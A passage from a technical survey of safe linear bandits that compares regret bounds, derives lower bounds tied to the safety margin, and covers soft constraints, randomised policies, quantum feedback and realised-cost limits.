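| Slack at the optimum $\Delta$ | $\tau$ minus the cost of the best safe action $x^*$ | "safety gap" in Amani and colleagues (2019) | 0 |
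| Gap between directions $g$ | reward of $x^*$ minus the best safe reward in any other direction | "reward gap" in Hutchinson and colleagues | 0 |

Gangrade and Saligrama also use "reward gap", but for the reward shortfall $D$ of the known safe action, which is 0.870 in the disc.

These quantities can vary independently. Raising the threshold in the disc to 0.9 gives a margin of 0.9 and a slack of 0.1, but the gap between directions stays at zero. The smaller disc with an added segment, used earlier for ROFUL, has the same margin and slack as the original disc but a gap of 0.370.

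The margin appears in every bound in the next table because the learner always starts from $x_0$. Only the Safe-LUCB bound for known slack depends on $\Delta$, and only the PD-ROFUL bound depends on $g$.

### The upper bounds side by side

The table leaves out constants and logarithms. For all algorithms except LC-LUCB and S-COLTS, $x_0$ is the origin and $\Gamma = \tau$.

| Algorithm | Regret | Special conditions |
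|---|---|---|
| Safe-LUCB, any slack | $(dT/\Gamma^2)^{2/3}$ | never measures costs |
| Safe-LUCB, known slack | $d\sqrt T + d^2/(\Gamma^2\Delta^2)$ | never measures costs |
| Safe-LTS | $d^{3/2}\sqrt T/\Gamma$ | |
| S-COLTS | $(1+D/\Gamma)\,d^{3/2}\sqrt T + d^2D/\Gamma^2$ | |
| LC-LUCB | $(1+(1-r_0)/\Gamma)\,d\sqrt T$ | |
| ROFUL | $d\sqrt T/\Gamma$ | |
| PD-ROFUL | $\sqrt T/\Gamma + d^2/(\Gamma^2 g)$ | known positive $g$ |
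| Safe-PE | $\sqrt{dT}/\Gamma^2$ | finitely many directions |

The Safe-LUCB entries assume that the learner explores on the largest sphere that the norm bound guarantees to be safe.

In most rows the term that grows with $\sqrt T$ is divided by the margin, so halving the margin roughly doubles the regret bound however long the run is. Gangrade and Saligrama note that the factor $1+D/\Gamma$ appears in all known bounds of this kind and suggest reading it as the "price" of always being safe. Safe-LUCB with known slack is an exception, because a small margin lengthens its initial exploration but doesn't affect the $\sqrt T$ term.

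### A lower bound for every safe learner

Pacchiano and colleagues prove that for any safe algorithm there is a pair of reward and cost vectors on which

$$\text{Regret}(T) \ \ge\ B = \max\left(\frac{d\sqrt T}{8e^2},\ \frac{1-r_0}{21\,\Gamma^2}\right), \qquad \text{provided that } T \ge \max\left(d-1,\ \frac{168\,e\,B}{1-r_0}\right).$$

The $d\sqrt T$ term comes from ordinary linear bandits. These are safe linear bandits whose constraint rules out no actions, so safe linear bandits can't be easier in the worst case. The $1/\Gamma^2$ term is due to the safety constraint.

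With $d = 10$, $r_0 = 0.5$, $\Gamma = 0.01$ and $T = 250{,}000$, the $d\sqrt T$ term is about 85 and the margin term is about 238. The theorem requires at least about 217,000 rounds, so it applies, and every safe learner has a regret of at least 238 on some problem with these values. After about 2 million rounds, the $d\sqrt T$ term is larger and the lower bound no longer depends on the margin.

The margin term can be the larger one only if $\Gamma$ is below about $0.6(1-r_0)/d$, which is 0.03 in this example. With a larger margin, the theorem gives only the lower bound for ordinary linear bandits.

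The theorem also shows that a margin of order $1/\sqrt T$ can force regret proportional to $T$. When the margin term is the larger one, the condition on $T$ becomes $T \ge 8e/\Gamma^2$, or about $22/\Gamma^2$. In the shortest run this allows, $\Gamma$ is about $4.7/\sqrt T$ and the lower bound is $(1-r_0)T/457$, a fixed fraction of the most a learner can lose by always playing $x_0$. This happens because $T$ noisy measurements determine a cost only to within about $1/\sqrt T$. If the margin is no larger than that, the run may end before the learner knows whether a promising action is just below or just above the limit.

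Pacchiano and colleagues also consider a margin that shrinks more slowly, $\Gamma = 1/(\sqrt d\,T^{3/8})$. If $r_0$ is at most 0.5, the regret is at least of order $d\,T^{3/4}$, compared with $d\sqrt T$ without a limit. Given the theorem's constants, this example applies only to runs of at least about $224{,}000\,d^4$ rounds.

### Where the $1/\Gamma^2$ comes from

In the proof, a learner mixes $d$ slot machines, or arms. An action is a list of probabilities, one for each arm, and the limit applies to the average cost of the mixture. The set of actions is therefore convex, and mean reward and mean cost are linear in the probabilities. All measurements have normal noise with variance 1.

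Let $h = (1-r_0)/7$. Three of the arms matter:

| Arm | Mean reward | Mean cost in case 1 | Mean cost in case 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known safe arm | $r_0$ | $\tau - \Gamma$ | $\tau - \Gamma$ |
| Best-paying arm | $r_0 + 7h = 1$ | $\tau + 2\Gamma$ | $\tau + 2\Gamma$ |
| Uncertain arm | $r_0 + 3h$ | $\tau + 2\Gamma$ | $\tau - \Gamma$ |

The remaining arms are never worth playing. The two cases differ only in the cost of the uncertain arm.

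In case 1, the best safe mixture plays the known safe arm two thirds of the time and the highest-reward arm one third of the time. The uncertain arm has the same cost as the highest-reward arm but gives $4h$ less reward, so each play of the uncertain arm loses $4h$. In case 2, the uncertain arm has the same cost as the known safe arm but gives $3h$ more reward, so the learner should never play the known safe arm and loses $3h$ each time it does.

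To have low regret in both cases, a learner must usually play the known safe arm for at least half of the run in case 1 and rarely do so in case 2. It can tell the cases apart only by playing the uncertain arm, whose cost differs between them by $3\Gamma$.

The proof measures the evidence by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which describes how different the learner's data are in the two cases. Each play of the uncertain arm adds $(3\Gamma)^2/2$ to it. For the behaviour to differ as much as low regret requires, the total has to reach at least $1/2$, so in case 1 the learner must play the uncertain arm at least $1/(9\Gamma^2)$ times on average. Each of these plays loses $4h$, and the total loss is

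$$\frac{4h}{9\Gamma^2} = \frac{4(1-r_0)}{63\,\Gamma^2} > \frac{1-r_0}{21\,\Gamma^2}.$$

The printed proof contains two errors. It gives the divergence per play as $2\Gamma^2$ instead of $9\Gamma^2/2$, and it treats playing only the uncertain arm as optimal in case 2, although playing the highest-reward arm one third of the time and the uncertain arm otherwise gives more reward. Neither error affects the constant 21, because the proof also underestimates the loss from each play of the uncertain arm, and the loss it assigns to playing the known safe arm in case 2 is correct.

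### Does the margin multiply $\sqrt T$ or add to it?

In the upper bound for LC-LUCB, a factor that depends on the margin multiplies $\sqrt T$, whereas the margin affects the lower bound only through a term that doesn't grow with $T$. For a fixed margin and very large $T$, the lower bound is therefore $d\sqrt T/(8e^2)$, and the upper bound is larger by a factor of order $1+(1-r_0)/\Gamma$, ignoring logarithmic factors.

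In the example with 250,000 rounds, the lower bound on regret is 238. With noise of scale 1, $\lambda = S = L = 1$ and $\delta = 0.01$, the upper bound for LC-LUCB is about 10 million. A learner that always plays $x_0$ has regret of at most 125,000, and the LC-LUCB bound doesn't drop below this strategy's maximum regret until about 5 billion rounds. The two theorems therefore leave open whether the worst-case regret in this example is closer to 238 or to 125,000.

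Pacchiano and colleagues leave open whether the power of $\Gamma$ in their lower bound is the best possible. Their bound holds from about $22/\Gamma^2$ rounds onwards. No bound that holds from that point can have a higher power of $1/\Gamma$, because always playing $x_0$ for that many rounds gives regret of at most about $22(1-r_0)/\Gamma^2$. A higher power could hold only for longer runs, so the more useful question is how the lower bound should grow with $T$.

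A small change to the one-dimensional example of Chen and colleagues (2022) shows that the margin must multiply $\sqrt T$. The learner picks a number $x$ between 0 and 1, earns $x$, and must keep the cost $ax$ at or below $\Gamma$. It knows that $x = 0$ is safe with margin $\Gamma$, and it measures the cost with normal noise of variance 1. Suppose $a$ is either

$$\Gamma \qquad\text{or}\qquad \Gamma + \frac{1}{2\sqrt T}.$$

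With the smaller value, $x = 1$ is safe and optimal. With the larger value, $x$ must not exceed $\Gamma/(\Gamma + 1/(2\sqrt T))$.

In any round, the mean costs in the two cases differ by at most $1/(2\sqrt T)$. The divergence over the whole run is therefore at most $T \cdot \frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{1}{4T} = 1/8$. By Pinsker's inequality, the probability of any event then differs between the cases by at most $1/4$. A safe learner stays below the stricter limit throughout the run with probability at least $1-\delta$ when that limit applies, so it also does this with probability at least $3/4 - \delta$ when it doesn't. It then loses at least $1/(1+2\Gamma\sqrt T)$ in every round, and

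$$\text{Regret}(T) \ \ge\ \frac{T}{1 + 2\Gamma\sqrt T}.$$

This is about $\sqrt T/(2\Gamma)$ when the margin $\Gamma$ is well above $1/\sqrt T$, and $T/3$ when $\Gamma = 1/\sqrt T$. The argument holds even if the learner knows the reward vector and the margin.

To match the earlier example, let $x_0$ have a reward of 0.5 and let the reward rise to 1 at $x = 1$. This halves the loss, so with $\Gamma = 0.01$ and $T = 250{,}000$ the regret is at least about 11,400 with probability at least $3/4-\delta$. The margin term in the theorem of Pacchiano and colleagues was 238.

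### The dimension multiplies as well

A similar construction brings in the dimension. The learner picks a level $s$ between 0 and 1 and also $k$ settings $z_1, \dots, z_k$, each between −1 and 1. It earns $s$, and its mean cost is

$$2\Gamma s + \frac{1}{\sqrt T}\sum_{i=1}^k v_i z_i ,$$

where each $v_i$ is an unknown sign. The limit is $\Gamma$, and the origin is safe with margin $\Gamma$.

The settings add no reward themselves, but good settings lower the cost and so allow a higher level $s$. Each unit of cost saved allows $1/(2\Gamma)$ more units of reward. If a learner's settings have a cost $u$ higher than the best ones, it must choose a level at least $u/(2\Gamma)$ below the best one to stay safe.

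Finding the best settings from noisy cost measurements is the same problem that gives the $d\sqrt T$ term in the theorem of Pacchiano and colleagues. For some choice of signs, the expected excess cost over the run is at least $k\sqrt T/(8e^2)$. The expected regret of a learner that is always safe is therefore at least

$$\frac{k\sqrt T}{16\,e^2\,\Gamma}.$$

Allowing a small enough failure probability changes only the constant. The construction needs $T \ge k^2/\Gamma^2$, since otherwise the best level would exceed 1. When $T$ is smaller, using only about $\Gamma\sqrt T$ settings gives regret of order $T$, as long as $\Gamma\sqrt T$ is at least 1.

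Since $k$ can be nearly as large as $d$, this matches the LC-LUCB bound of order $d\sqrt T/\Gamma$ up to constants and logarithms when the reward shortfall is not small. No algorithm can substantially improve this bound's dependence on $d$, $\Gamma$ and $T$ for every problem at once. A learner can still do better on easier problems, where the slack and the gap between directions matter.

In the one-dimensional example, the best action lies on the limit when $a = \Gamma$, so its slack is zero. If the slack is at least some fixed amount, the argument fails, because a change of order $1/\sqrt T$ in the cost vector can't make the best action unsafe when $T$ is large. The Safe-LUCB bound with known slack shows that the margin then needs to add only a term logarithmic in $T$ to the regret.

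A gap between directions doesn't remove the factor $1/\Gamma$. The one-dimensional example has only one direction, so the learner knows the best direction from the start, yet its regret is still of order $\sqrt T/\Gamma$. PD-ROFUL's leading term is therefore also optimal up to logarithmic factors. For a finite number of directions, the Safe-PE bound contains $\sqrt{dT}/\Gamma^2$, and the lower bounds here don't show whether the second factor of $1/\Gamma$ is necessary.

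### Quantum measurements

All these lower bounds are for a learner that gets one noisy measurement of the reward and the cost in each round. Zhang and colleagues study a learner with much stronger feedback. Their motivating example is a quantum computer simulating the microwave pulse that reads out a quantum bit. A stronger pulse gives a more accurate reading but is more likely to push the bit into a higher energy level, and the probability of this must stay below a limit.

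Here the reward and cost come from a quantum circuit that the learner can run forwards or backwards. The circuit prepares a superposition of all possible outcomes, which the learner can process before measuring. This access, called coherent feedback, lets the learner estimate a mean to accuracy $\epsilon$ with about $1/\epsilon$ runs of the circuit, instead of about $1/\epsilon^2$ ordinary measurements. Each run counts as one round and must still use a safe action.

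With $m$ constraints and a known safe action, their algorithm QRS-COLTS, a quantum version of S-COLTS, has regret of order

$$\sqrt{m+1}\;d^2\left(1+\frac D\Gamma\right)\log^{3/2} T$$

up to further logarithmic factors. To see why $\sqrt T$ disappears, suppose that the learner repeats an action until its error bar has shrunk by a constant factor. If the error bar starts at width $w$, the learner loses about $w$ in each round, up to other factors. Ordinary measurements require about $1/w^2$ rounds, for a total loss of about $1/w$. Coherent feedback requires only about $1/w$ rounds, so the total loss is roughly constant however small $w$ is. Each such stage multiplies the determinant of the Gram matrix by at least a constant factor, so there are only about $d\log T$ stages.

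The improvement depends entirely on the feedback. Zhang and colleagues show that any learner that gets only ordinary measurements has expected regret of at least order $(d-1)\sqrt T$ on some problem, for $d \ge 2$ and $T \ge (d-1)^2$. This holds even if the learner processes the data on a quantum computer between rounds.

They also prove that safety has a cost with coherent feedback. The learner again picks a number $z$ between 0 and 1 and earns $Dz$. The limit is $1/2$, and the mean cost is either $1/2 - \Gamma$ for every $z$, or $1/2 - \Gamma + 2\Gamma z$. The learner may go up to 1 in the first case but only up to $1/2$ in the second. If it is safe with probability at least $3/4$ in both, then in the first case, with probability at least $1/2$,

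$$\text{Regret}(T) \ \ge\ \frac D2\,\min\left(T,\ 1+\left\lfloor\frac{1}{12\,\Gamma}\right\rfloor\right).$$

This holds for $\Gamma$ up to $1/8$ and $D$ up to $1/2$, even if the learner knows $\Gamma$ exactly. The two cases differ by at most $3\Gamma$ in each run of the circuit, so the learner needs on the order of $1/\Gamma$ runs before it can safely go above $1/2$.

The difference between $1/\Gamma$ here and $1/\Gamma^2$ in the theorem of Pacchiano and colleagues comes from the feedback, not from a weaker proof. With ordinary yes-or-no measurements in the same two cases, each round with $z \le 1/2$ adds at most about $4.3\,\Gamma^2$ to the divergence, so the same reasoning gives about $1/(34\Gamma^2)$ in place of $1/(12\Gamma)$. For $\Gamma = 0.01$ and $D = 0.5$, the lower bound is 2.25 with coherent feedback and about 73 with ordinary measurements. The upper bounds differ in the same way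 because S-COLTS may have to play $x_0$ on the order of $1/\Gamma^2$ times before it can rely on the margin, and QRS-COLTS only on the order of $1/\Gamma$ times.

For a fixed margin and a fixed number of constraints, the dependence on dimension is nearly settled. Zhang and colleagues prove a lower bound of order $d^{3/2}\log(1+T/d^{3/2})$ and show that a learner able to solve a hard optimisation problem in every stage achieves $d^{3/2}$ up to logarithms. They credit the AI model GPT-6 Astra Pro with proposing this algorithm and the lower bounds, which they then checked. They leave open whether $D/\Gamma$ must multiply the factors for dimension and horizon, as it does in their upper bounds. The construction with $k$ settings doesn't answer this, because with coherent feedback a learner can detect differences of size $1/\sqrt T$ in about $\sqrt T$ rounds instead of $T$.

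## What changes if the safety requirement is weaker or stronger?

The factor $1/\Gamma$ in the regret comes from requiring every action, from the first round on, to have a mean cost within the limit. Some applications can tolerate small violations during learning. In others, it is enough to limit the cost averaged over the learner's random choice of action. Where a single bad outcome does serious harm, a limit on the mean is too weak, and the learner has to control the cost that actually occurs.

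### Allowing small violations

In some problems, the learner has no known safe action that it can explore from. *Safe Linear Bandits over Unknown Polytopes* (Gangrade, Chen and Saligrama, 2024) gives the example of a drug that patients can only take with a second drug that controls its side effects. If $x_1$ and $x_2$ are the two doses, the limit might be $a_1x_1 - a_2x_2 \le 0$. Setting both doses to zero is safe, but it lies exactly on the limit, so the learner has no margin for exploring from there. In crowdsourcing, a company can't identify a task assignment that meets its quality standard until it knows how good its workers are.

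Soft enforcement drops the safe action and measures the violations instead:

$$\text{Risk}(T) = \sum_{t=1}^T \max\big(0,\ \langle x_t, \mu^*\rangle - \tau\big).$$

If there are several constraints, each round adds only the largest violation to the risk. The learner must make both regret and risk grow more slowly than $T$. A very cautious action doesn't reduce the risk from earlier rounds, and an unsafe action with a high reward doesn't reduce the regret. Both can therefore stay small only if most actions are nearly safe and nearly optimal.

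In the 2022 version of the same work, Chen and colleagues argue that many real limits are less strict than they look. A limit on a mean already allows some harmful outcomes, and exceeding it slightly adds only a few more. Engineers also build wide safety factors into their components. This argument works when harm increases gradually past the limit, but not when it jumps at the threshold, for example when a slightly overloaded power line shuts down.

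### Optimism about both reward and cost

Like ROFUL, Gangrade and colleagues' algorithm DOSS ("Doubly-Optimistic Safe Selection") finds the action with the highest optimistic reward in the optimistic set, but it plays that action at full length instead of shortening it.

The proof takes two lines. As long as the error bars hold, $x^*$ is in the optimistic set, so the usual UCB argument applies and the learner loses at most twice the confidence width $w_t$ of its action. The estimated cost of that action minus $w_t$ is at most $\tau$, and the true cost is at most the estimated cost plus $w_t$, so the action exceeds the limit by at most $2w_t$. The elliptical potential lemma then bounds both sums:

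$$\text{Regret}(T),\ \text{Risk}(T) \ \le\ 2\beta_T\sqrt{2dT\log(1+T/d)} .$$

Each bound is of order $d\sqrt T$ up to logarithms and equals the regret bound for a linear bandit without a limit. For the disc over 10,000 rounds, each bound is about 1,780, compared with 6,230 for the regret of LC-LUCB. In the one-round example used for ROFUL, DOSS would have no regret but would exceed the limit by 0.154.

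These bounds don't depend on the safety margin. This can make a large difference, as in the earlier one-dimensional example where every safe learner must incur regret of about $\sqrt T/(2\Gamma)$. The learner earns $x$ and must keep $ax \le \Gamma$, where $a$ is either $\Gamma$ or $\Gamma + 1/(2\sqrt T)$. A learner that always plays $x = 1$ has no regret in either case, and its risk is at most $\sqrt T/2$. With $\Gamma = 0.01$ and 250,000 rounds, its risk is at most 250, while the earlier lower bound on regret for a learner that is always safe was about 11,400, with only half as much reward at stake.

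### Why regret and risk cannot both be small

A soft limit doesn't remove the $\sqrt T$ growth. Gangrade and colleagues prove that for every algorithm there is a problem on which either the expected regret or the expected risk is at least of order $\sqrt T$. Their proof uses the one-dimensional example that showed why the regret of PD-ROFUL still grows like $\sqrt T$. The learner earns $x$ and should keep $ax \le 1/4$, where $a$ is either $(1+\epsilon)/2$ or $(1-\epsilon)/2$.

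The best safe action is $1/(2(1+\epsilon))$ for the larger $a$ and $1/(2(1-\epsilon))$ for the smaller one. Let $m$ be their midpoint. Every action is bad for at least one of the two values of $a$. If $a$ is the smaller value, each action up to $m$ loses at least $\epsilon/2$ in reward. If $a$ is the larger value, each action above $m$ exceeds the limit by at least $\epsilon/4$.

Set $\epsilon = 1/\sqrt T$ and let the cost measurements have normal noise of variance 1. The divergence between the two cases over the whole run is at most $1/2$, so by Pinsker's inequality the probability of any event differs between them by at most $1/2$. The expected number of bad rounds, summed over the two cases, is therefore at least $T/2$, so the expected regret in one case or the expected risk in the other is at least $\sqrt T/12$.

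This is surprising because the problem looks easy. For $T \ge 16$, action 0 earns at least 0.4 less than the best action, and action 1 exceeds the limit by at least $1/8$. If the learner knew the limit, it would only have to compare the ends of the safe interval, and optimistic play would have regret of order $\log^2 T$. Ordinary lower bounds of order $\sqrt T$ rely on actions with almost equal rewards. Here the learner can quickly rule out the clearly bad actions, but after $t$ rounds it can locate the best one only to within about $1/\sqrt t$.

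The same difficulty appears when a learner only has to identify the best safe policy at the end. *Safely Optimal* (Das, Azize and Basu, 2026) shows that, in bandits with unknown linear constraints, identifying this policy exactly is statistically unstable.

Under the lower bound, a learner can choose whether its regret or its risk grows like $\sqrt T$. LC-LUCB has zero risk, and its regret grows like $\sqrt T$. On some problems, DOSS has lower regret, but its risk grows like $\sqrt T$.

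### Lower regret on polytopes

If the known limits on the actions are all linear, the action set is a polytope, a shape with flat sides and finitely many corners. The unknown limits cut off part of it, leaving a safe set that is also a polytope. Gangrade and colleagues prove that in this case DOSS has regret of order $d^2\log^2 T$ for a fixed problem, while its risk remains of order $d\sqrt T$.

The proof uses constraints instead of the positions of corners. The usual argument for polytopes compares the corners, which doesn't work here because the learner doesn't know where the unknown limit puts them. In $d$ dimensions, a corner is a point where $d$ independent constraints hold with equality. DOSS always plays a point where $d$ constraints hold with equality if we replace the unknown constraints with versions that are still plausible given the data.

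In a two-dimensional example, the learner maximises $x_1 + 2x_2$ subject to three known constraints, $0 \le x_2 \le x_1 \le 1$, and one unknown constraint, $x_2 \le 1/2$. The best safe action is $(1, 1/2)$, where $x_1 \le 1$ and $x_2 \le 1/2$ hold with equality. The learner can go wrong by choosing the wrong pair of constraints to hold with equality, or by choosing the right pair but misjudging where they meet.

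Take the wrong pair $x_2 \le x_1$ and $x_2 \le 1/2$, which meet at $(1/2, 1/2)$ with a reward of $3/2$ instead of 2. Let $\rho$ be twice the confidence width of the action played. Errors in the estimated limit can move the meeting point as far as $(1/2+\rho,\ 1/2+\rho)$, where the reward is $3/2 + 3\rho$. But DOSS never loses more than $\rho$ in a round. It can therefore choose this pair only if

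$$\tfrac32 + 3\rho \ \ge\ 2 - \rho, \qquad\text{that is,}\qquad \rho \ge \tfrac18 .$$

Another wrong pair, $x_2 \le x_1$ and $x_1 \le 1$, meets at $(1,1)$, which exceeds the unknown limit by $1/2$. DOSS can choose it only if $\rho \ge 1/2$. Let $G$ be the smallest value of $\rho$ at which any wrong set of constraints becomes possible, here $1/8$. (Gangrade and colleagues write $\Gamma$ for this quantity, which is unrelated to the safety margin.) The squared widths sum to at most order $d^2\log^2 T$, so DOSS chooses a wrong set in at most about $d^2\log^2 T/G^2$ rounds. The total loss in those rounds is of order $d^2\log^2 T/G$.

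When DOSS chooses the right pair, it plays $x_1 = 1$ and the largest $x_2$ that might still be safe. As long as the error bars hold, this $x_2$ is at least $1/2$, so the reward is at least 2 and the round adds nothing to the regret. Gangrade and colleagues prove the same for any polytope if any $d$ of the constraints that hold with equality at $x^*$ are linearly independent. They also show that some dependence on $1/G$ is unavoidable for any algorithm whose regret and risk both grow no faster than $T^{1-c}$ for some constant $c > 0$.

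An action that earns more than $x^*$ can't be safe. DOSS has low regret because, in all but a small number of rounds, it plays an action that is either exactly optimal or over the limit. The violations shrink as the error bars do, but when the limit is unknown, the learner may slightly exceed it in almost every round, however long the run. This makes DOSS unsuitable for applications that count violations regardless of their size.

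### Ignoring violations below a tolerance

Most violations are tiny, so the risk falls sharply if we count only those larger than a tolerance $\varepsilon$. DOSS can exceed the limit by more than $\varepsilon$ only in rounds where $2w_t > \varepsilon$, and in those rounds $2w_t < (2w_t)^2/\varepsilon$. The sum of squared widths grows only like a power of $\log T$, so violations larger than $\varepsilon$ total at most order $d^2\log^2 T/\varepsilon$.

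For the disc with a tolerance of 0.05, the bounds compare as follows.

| Rounds | Bound on all violations | Bound on violations larger than 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 23,300 | 10,800 |
| 1 billion | 969,000 | 18,800 |

DOSS doesn't need the tolerance $\varepsilon$ as an input, and its guarantee holds for every $\varepsilon$ at once. It suits problems where the safety threshold is only an estimate, and the tolerance is then the estimate's likely error.

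The $\sqrt T$ also disappears if the learner has only finitely many actions, because it then only has to tell the best action apart from the others rather than locate it precisely. Regret and risk are both of order $d^2\log^2 T/\Delta_0$, where $\Delta_0$ is the smallest amount by which any other action either earns less reward than the best one or exceeds the limit. Gangrade and colleagues prove a similar result when the coefficients of the constraints come from a known finite list, as when a compound either binds to a receptor or doesn't.

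### Soft enforcement with random noise

DOSS must do the same hard search as ROFUL. Gangrade and Saligrama replace this search with the coupled random noise of S-COLTS in two further algorithms, E-COLTS and R-COLTS.

E-COLTS ("Exploratory COLTS") plays the action that maximizes the perturbed reward within the perturbed limits, without shortening it. This action exceeds the true limit by at most a confidence width, enlarged to cover the noise, so the risk is of order $d^{3/2}\sqrt T$. But S-COLTS also relied on its safe action to ensure that some action met the perturbed limits, and its look-back proof depended on that action too.

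E-COLTS replaces this with forced exploration. It cycles through a fixed list of well-separated actions until the number of such rounds exceeds a threshold of order $d^{3/2}\sqrt t$. In the disc, with the constants used so far, this takes about 740 of the first 10,000 rounds and 7,800 of the first million. These rounds may be unsafe, but they don't raise the order of the risk. They shrink every confidence width at least as fast as $t^{-1/4}$, so any action with a positive margin eventually meets the perturbed limits with slack, and the learner doesn't need to know any such action.

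Write $D(a)$ and $\Gamma(a)$ for the reward shortfall and safety margin of an action $a$. The regret of E-COLTS is at most

$$\min_{a:\,\Gamma(a)>0}\left\{\left(1+\frac{D(a)}{\Gamma(a)}\right)\tilde O\big(\sqrt{d^3T}\big) + \tilde O\!\left(\frac{d^3\|a\|^4}{\kappa^4\,\Gamma(a)^4}\right)\right\},$$

where $\kappa$ measures how far apart the exploratory actions are. Because of the minimum, the bound can be better than that of S-COLTS, which depends on the safe action that someone happened to supply. In the disc, the origin gives a factor $1+D/\Gamma$ of about 3.2. The action $(0.6, -0.8)$ has the same margin of 0.4 but a reward of 0.6, and it gives a factor of about 1.7. The disadvantage is the fourth power of the margin in the second term, which was only a square for S-COLTS. With a best available margin of 0.1, the factor $1/\Gamma(a)^4$ is 10,000.

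The bound gives no guarantee if no action has a positive margin. R-COLTS ("Resampling COLTS") requires only that some safe action exists. In each round it draws several noise vectors, solves the perturbed problem for each one, and plays the solution with the highest perturbed reward. With probability at least 0.28, a single draw lets $x^*$ meet all the perturbed limits and gives it a perturbed reward at least as high as its true reward. If at least one draw does this, the highest perturbed reward over all draws is at least the true reward of $x^*$.

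In round $t$, R-COLTS makes $1 + \lceil 4\log(t(t+1)/\delta)\rceil$ draws. With $\delta = 0.01$, that is 94 draws in round 10,000 and 130 in round 1,000,000. The probability that they all fail is at most $\delta/(t(t+1))$, and these probabilities sum to at most $\delta$ over the whole run. With high probability, the learner is therefore optimistic in every round, as in DOSS, and the same proof applies with the enlarged widths. Regret and risk are both of order $d^{3/2}\sqrt T$, regardless of the margins. These bounds also hold when the action set changes from round to round.

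| Algorithm | Requirement | Regret | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| DOSS | a safe action exists | $d\sqrt T$, or $d^2\log^2 T/G$ on polytopes | $d\sqrt T$ |
| E-COLTS | an action with positive margin exists, convex action set | $\min_a\,(1+D(a)/\Gamma(a))\,d^{3/2}\sqrt T$ plus a term in $1/\Gamma(a)^4$ | $d^{3/2}\sqrt T$ |
| R-COLTS | a safe action exists | $d^{3/2}\sqrt T$ | $d^{3/2}\sqrt T$ |

Gangrade and Saligrama expect that a single draw per round without forced exploration would usually be enough, but they have no proof. No one knows whether either algorithm has logarithmic regret on polytopes, as DOSS does.

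A learner could also use soft enforcement only until it finds a safe action with a good margin, then switch to an algorithm that never violates the limit. *Feasible Action Search for Bandit Linear Programs via Thompson Sampling* (Gangrade, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2025) studies this search as a separate problem.

### Limiting the average cost of a random choice

Pacchiano and colleagues also relax the requirement in a way that keeps the known safe action. In each round the learner chooses a probability distribution $\pi_t$ over the available actions and draws its action from it. The limit applies to the average cost of the draw:

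$$\mathbb E_{X\sim\pi_t}\big[\langle X,\mu^*\rangle\big] \ \le\ \tau \qquad\text{in every round } t.$$

The learner must still meet this limit in every round. Regret now compares the learner's average reward with that of the best distribution that meets the limit.

In the example of the company with a 2 per cent limit on opt-outs, the current notification policy has an opt-out rate of 1 per cent and a more engaging one has a rate of 4 per cent. The company can never use the new policy if every action must be safe, but if the limit applies to the average, it can use the new policy for each user with probability one third, because $\tfrac23\cdot 1 + \tfrac13\cdot 4 = 2$.

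The average reward and cost of a distribution depend only on its average feature vector $x_\pi = \mathbb E_{X\sim\pi}[X]$. The possible values of $x_\pi$ form the convex hull of the action set, which contains every line segment between two actions. The argument based on shrinking the best choice towards $x_0$ therefore works for any action set, including a list of separate arms. The algorithm OPLB ("Optimistic-Pessimistic Linear Bandit") applies LC-LUCB's method, including the enlarged reward bonus, to distributions instead of single actions.

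The proof needs one new step because the learner gets a measurement for the action it draws, not for $x_\pi$. The confidence width of $x_\pi$ is at most the average width of the actions in the distribution. Over many rounds, this average is close to the width of the actions drawn, so the elliptical potential lemma still applies. The regret is of order $(1+(1-r_0)/\Gamma)\,d\sqrt T$ up to logarithmic factors, the same as for LC-LUCB.

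The relaxed limit matters only when $x_\pi$ isn't an available action. If the action set is convex, like the disc, the learner can play $x_\pi$ itself, which has the same average reward and cost as randomising and is safe every time.

### Why mixing makes separate arms learnable

The difference is clearest with $K$ unrelated arms. A learner that may never play an unsafe arm can't learn about the other arms by playing its safe one. If only the average cost is limited, the learner can try any arm from the first round. When no arm's cost exceeds 1, it may play an untried arm with probability $\Gamma/(1-c_0)$ and the safe arm otherwise.

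This is the same fraction $\gamma$ that allowed small steps from the safe action in a star-convex set, but random mixing gives better measurements. Small steps multiply the number of rounds needed to learn the new action's cost by about $1/\gamma^2$. Random mixing multiplies it by only about $1/\gamma$, because the learner plays the new action in a fraction $\gamma$ of the rounds and measures its full cost each time. For the company above, where $\gamma$ is about 1 per cent, the two factors are 10,000 and 100.

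The multi-armed version of OPLB is called OPB ("Optimistic-Pessimistic Bandit"). It keeps a separate error bar for each arm and finds the best distribution by solving a linear program, an optimisation problem with a linear objective and linear constraints. With a single limit, such a program always has a solution that uses at most two arms. The regret is of order

$$\left(1+\frac{1-r_0}{\Gamma}\right)\sqrt{KT}$$

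up to logarithms. Treating the arms as $K$ coordinate vectors and running OPLB would give $K\sqrt T$ instead of $\sqrt{KT}$, ten times as much with 100 arms. OPB avoids the extra factor because it doesn't need an ellipsoid that covers all combinations of arms. The lower bound of order $(1-r_0)/\Gamma^2$ also applies to this setting, since its proof already let the learner mix slot machines.

A limit on the average doesn't guarantee that each draw is safe. In the example, a third of the users would get a policy with twice the permitted opt-out rate, and this would continue after the learner had finished learning, because the best distribution includes the unsafe policy. The risk of this policy, measured by the earlier formula, would grow in proportion to $T$. A limit on the average is reasonable when the total matters, as with the number of customers a company loses. It is hard to defend in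 a clinical trial, where giving one patient a placebo doesn't make up for giving another a dangerous dose.

### Limiting the cost that actually occurs

All the requirements so far concern mean costs. In many problems, the best safe action has a mean cost exactly at the limit. If the noise is symmetric, the realised cost of that action is above the limit half the time.

When every action has the same noise, of scale $R$, the realised cost exceeds the mean by more than $R\sqrt{2\log(1/\delta)}$ with probability at most $\delta$, so the user can lower the threshold by this amount and run any of the algorithms for mean costs. In the disc, with $R = 0.1$ and a tolerated probability of 1 per cent, the threshold falls from 0.4 to about 0.097. The reward of the best safe action falls from 0.870 to 0.674, and the leading factor in the LC-LUCB bound rises from 3.5 to about 11.

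No single correction works when the noise depends on the action. A faster car is less predictable than a slow one, and a high dose of a drug may have more variable effects than a low dose. Dragazis and Pacchiano (August 2026) study this case for a learner that chooses a dose between 0 and 1. In each round it first sees the features $X_t$ of a patient. The known factor by which the dose $a_t$ multiplies both the means and the noise is an increasing function $g$, with $g(0)=0$ and $g(1)=1$:

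$$r_t = g(a_t)\big(\langle X_t,\theta^*\rangle + \text{noise}\big), \qquad c_t = g(a_t)\big(\langle X_t,\mu^*\rangle + \text{noise}\big).$$

If the cost noise has scale $R$, the realised cost stays within the limit with probability at least $1-\delta$ whenever

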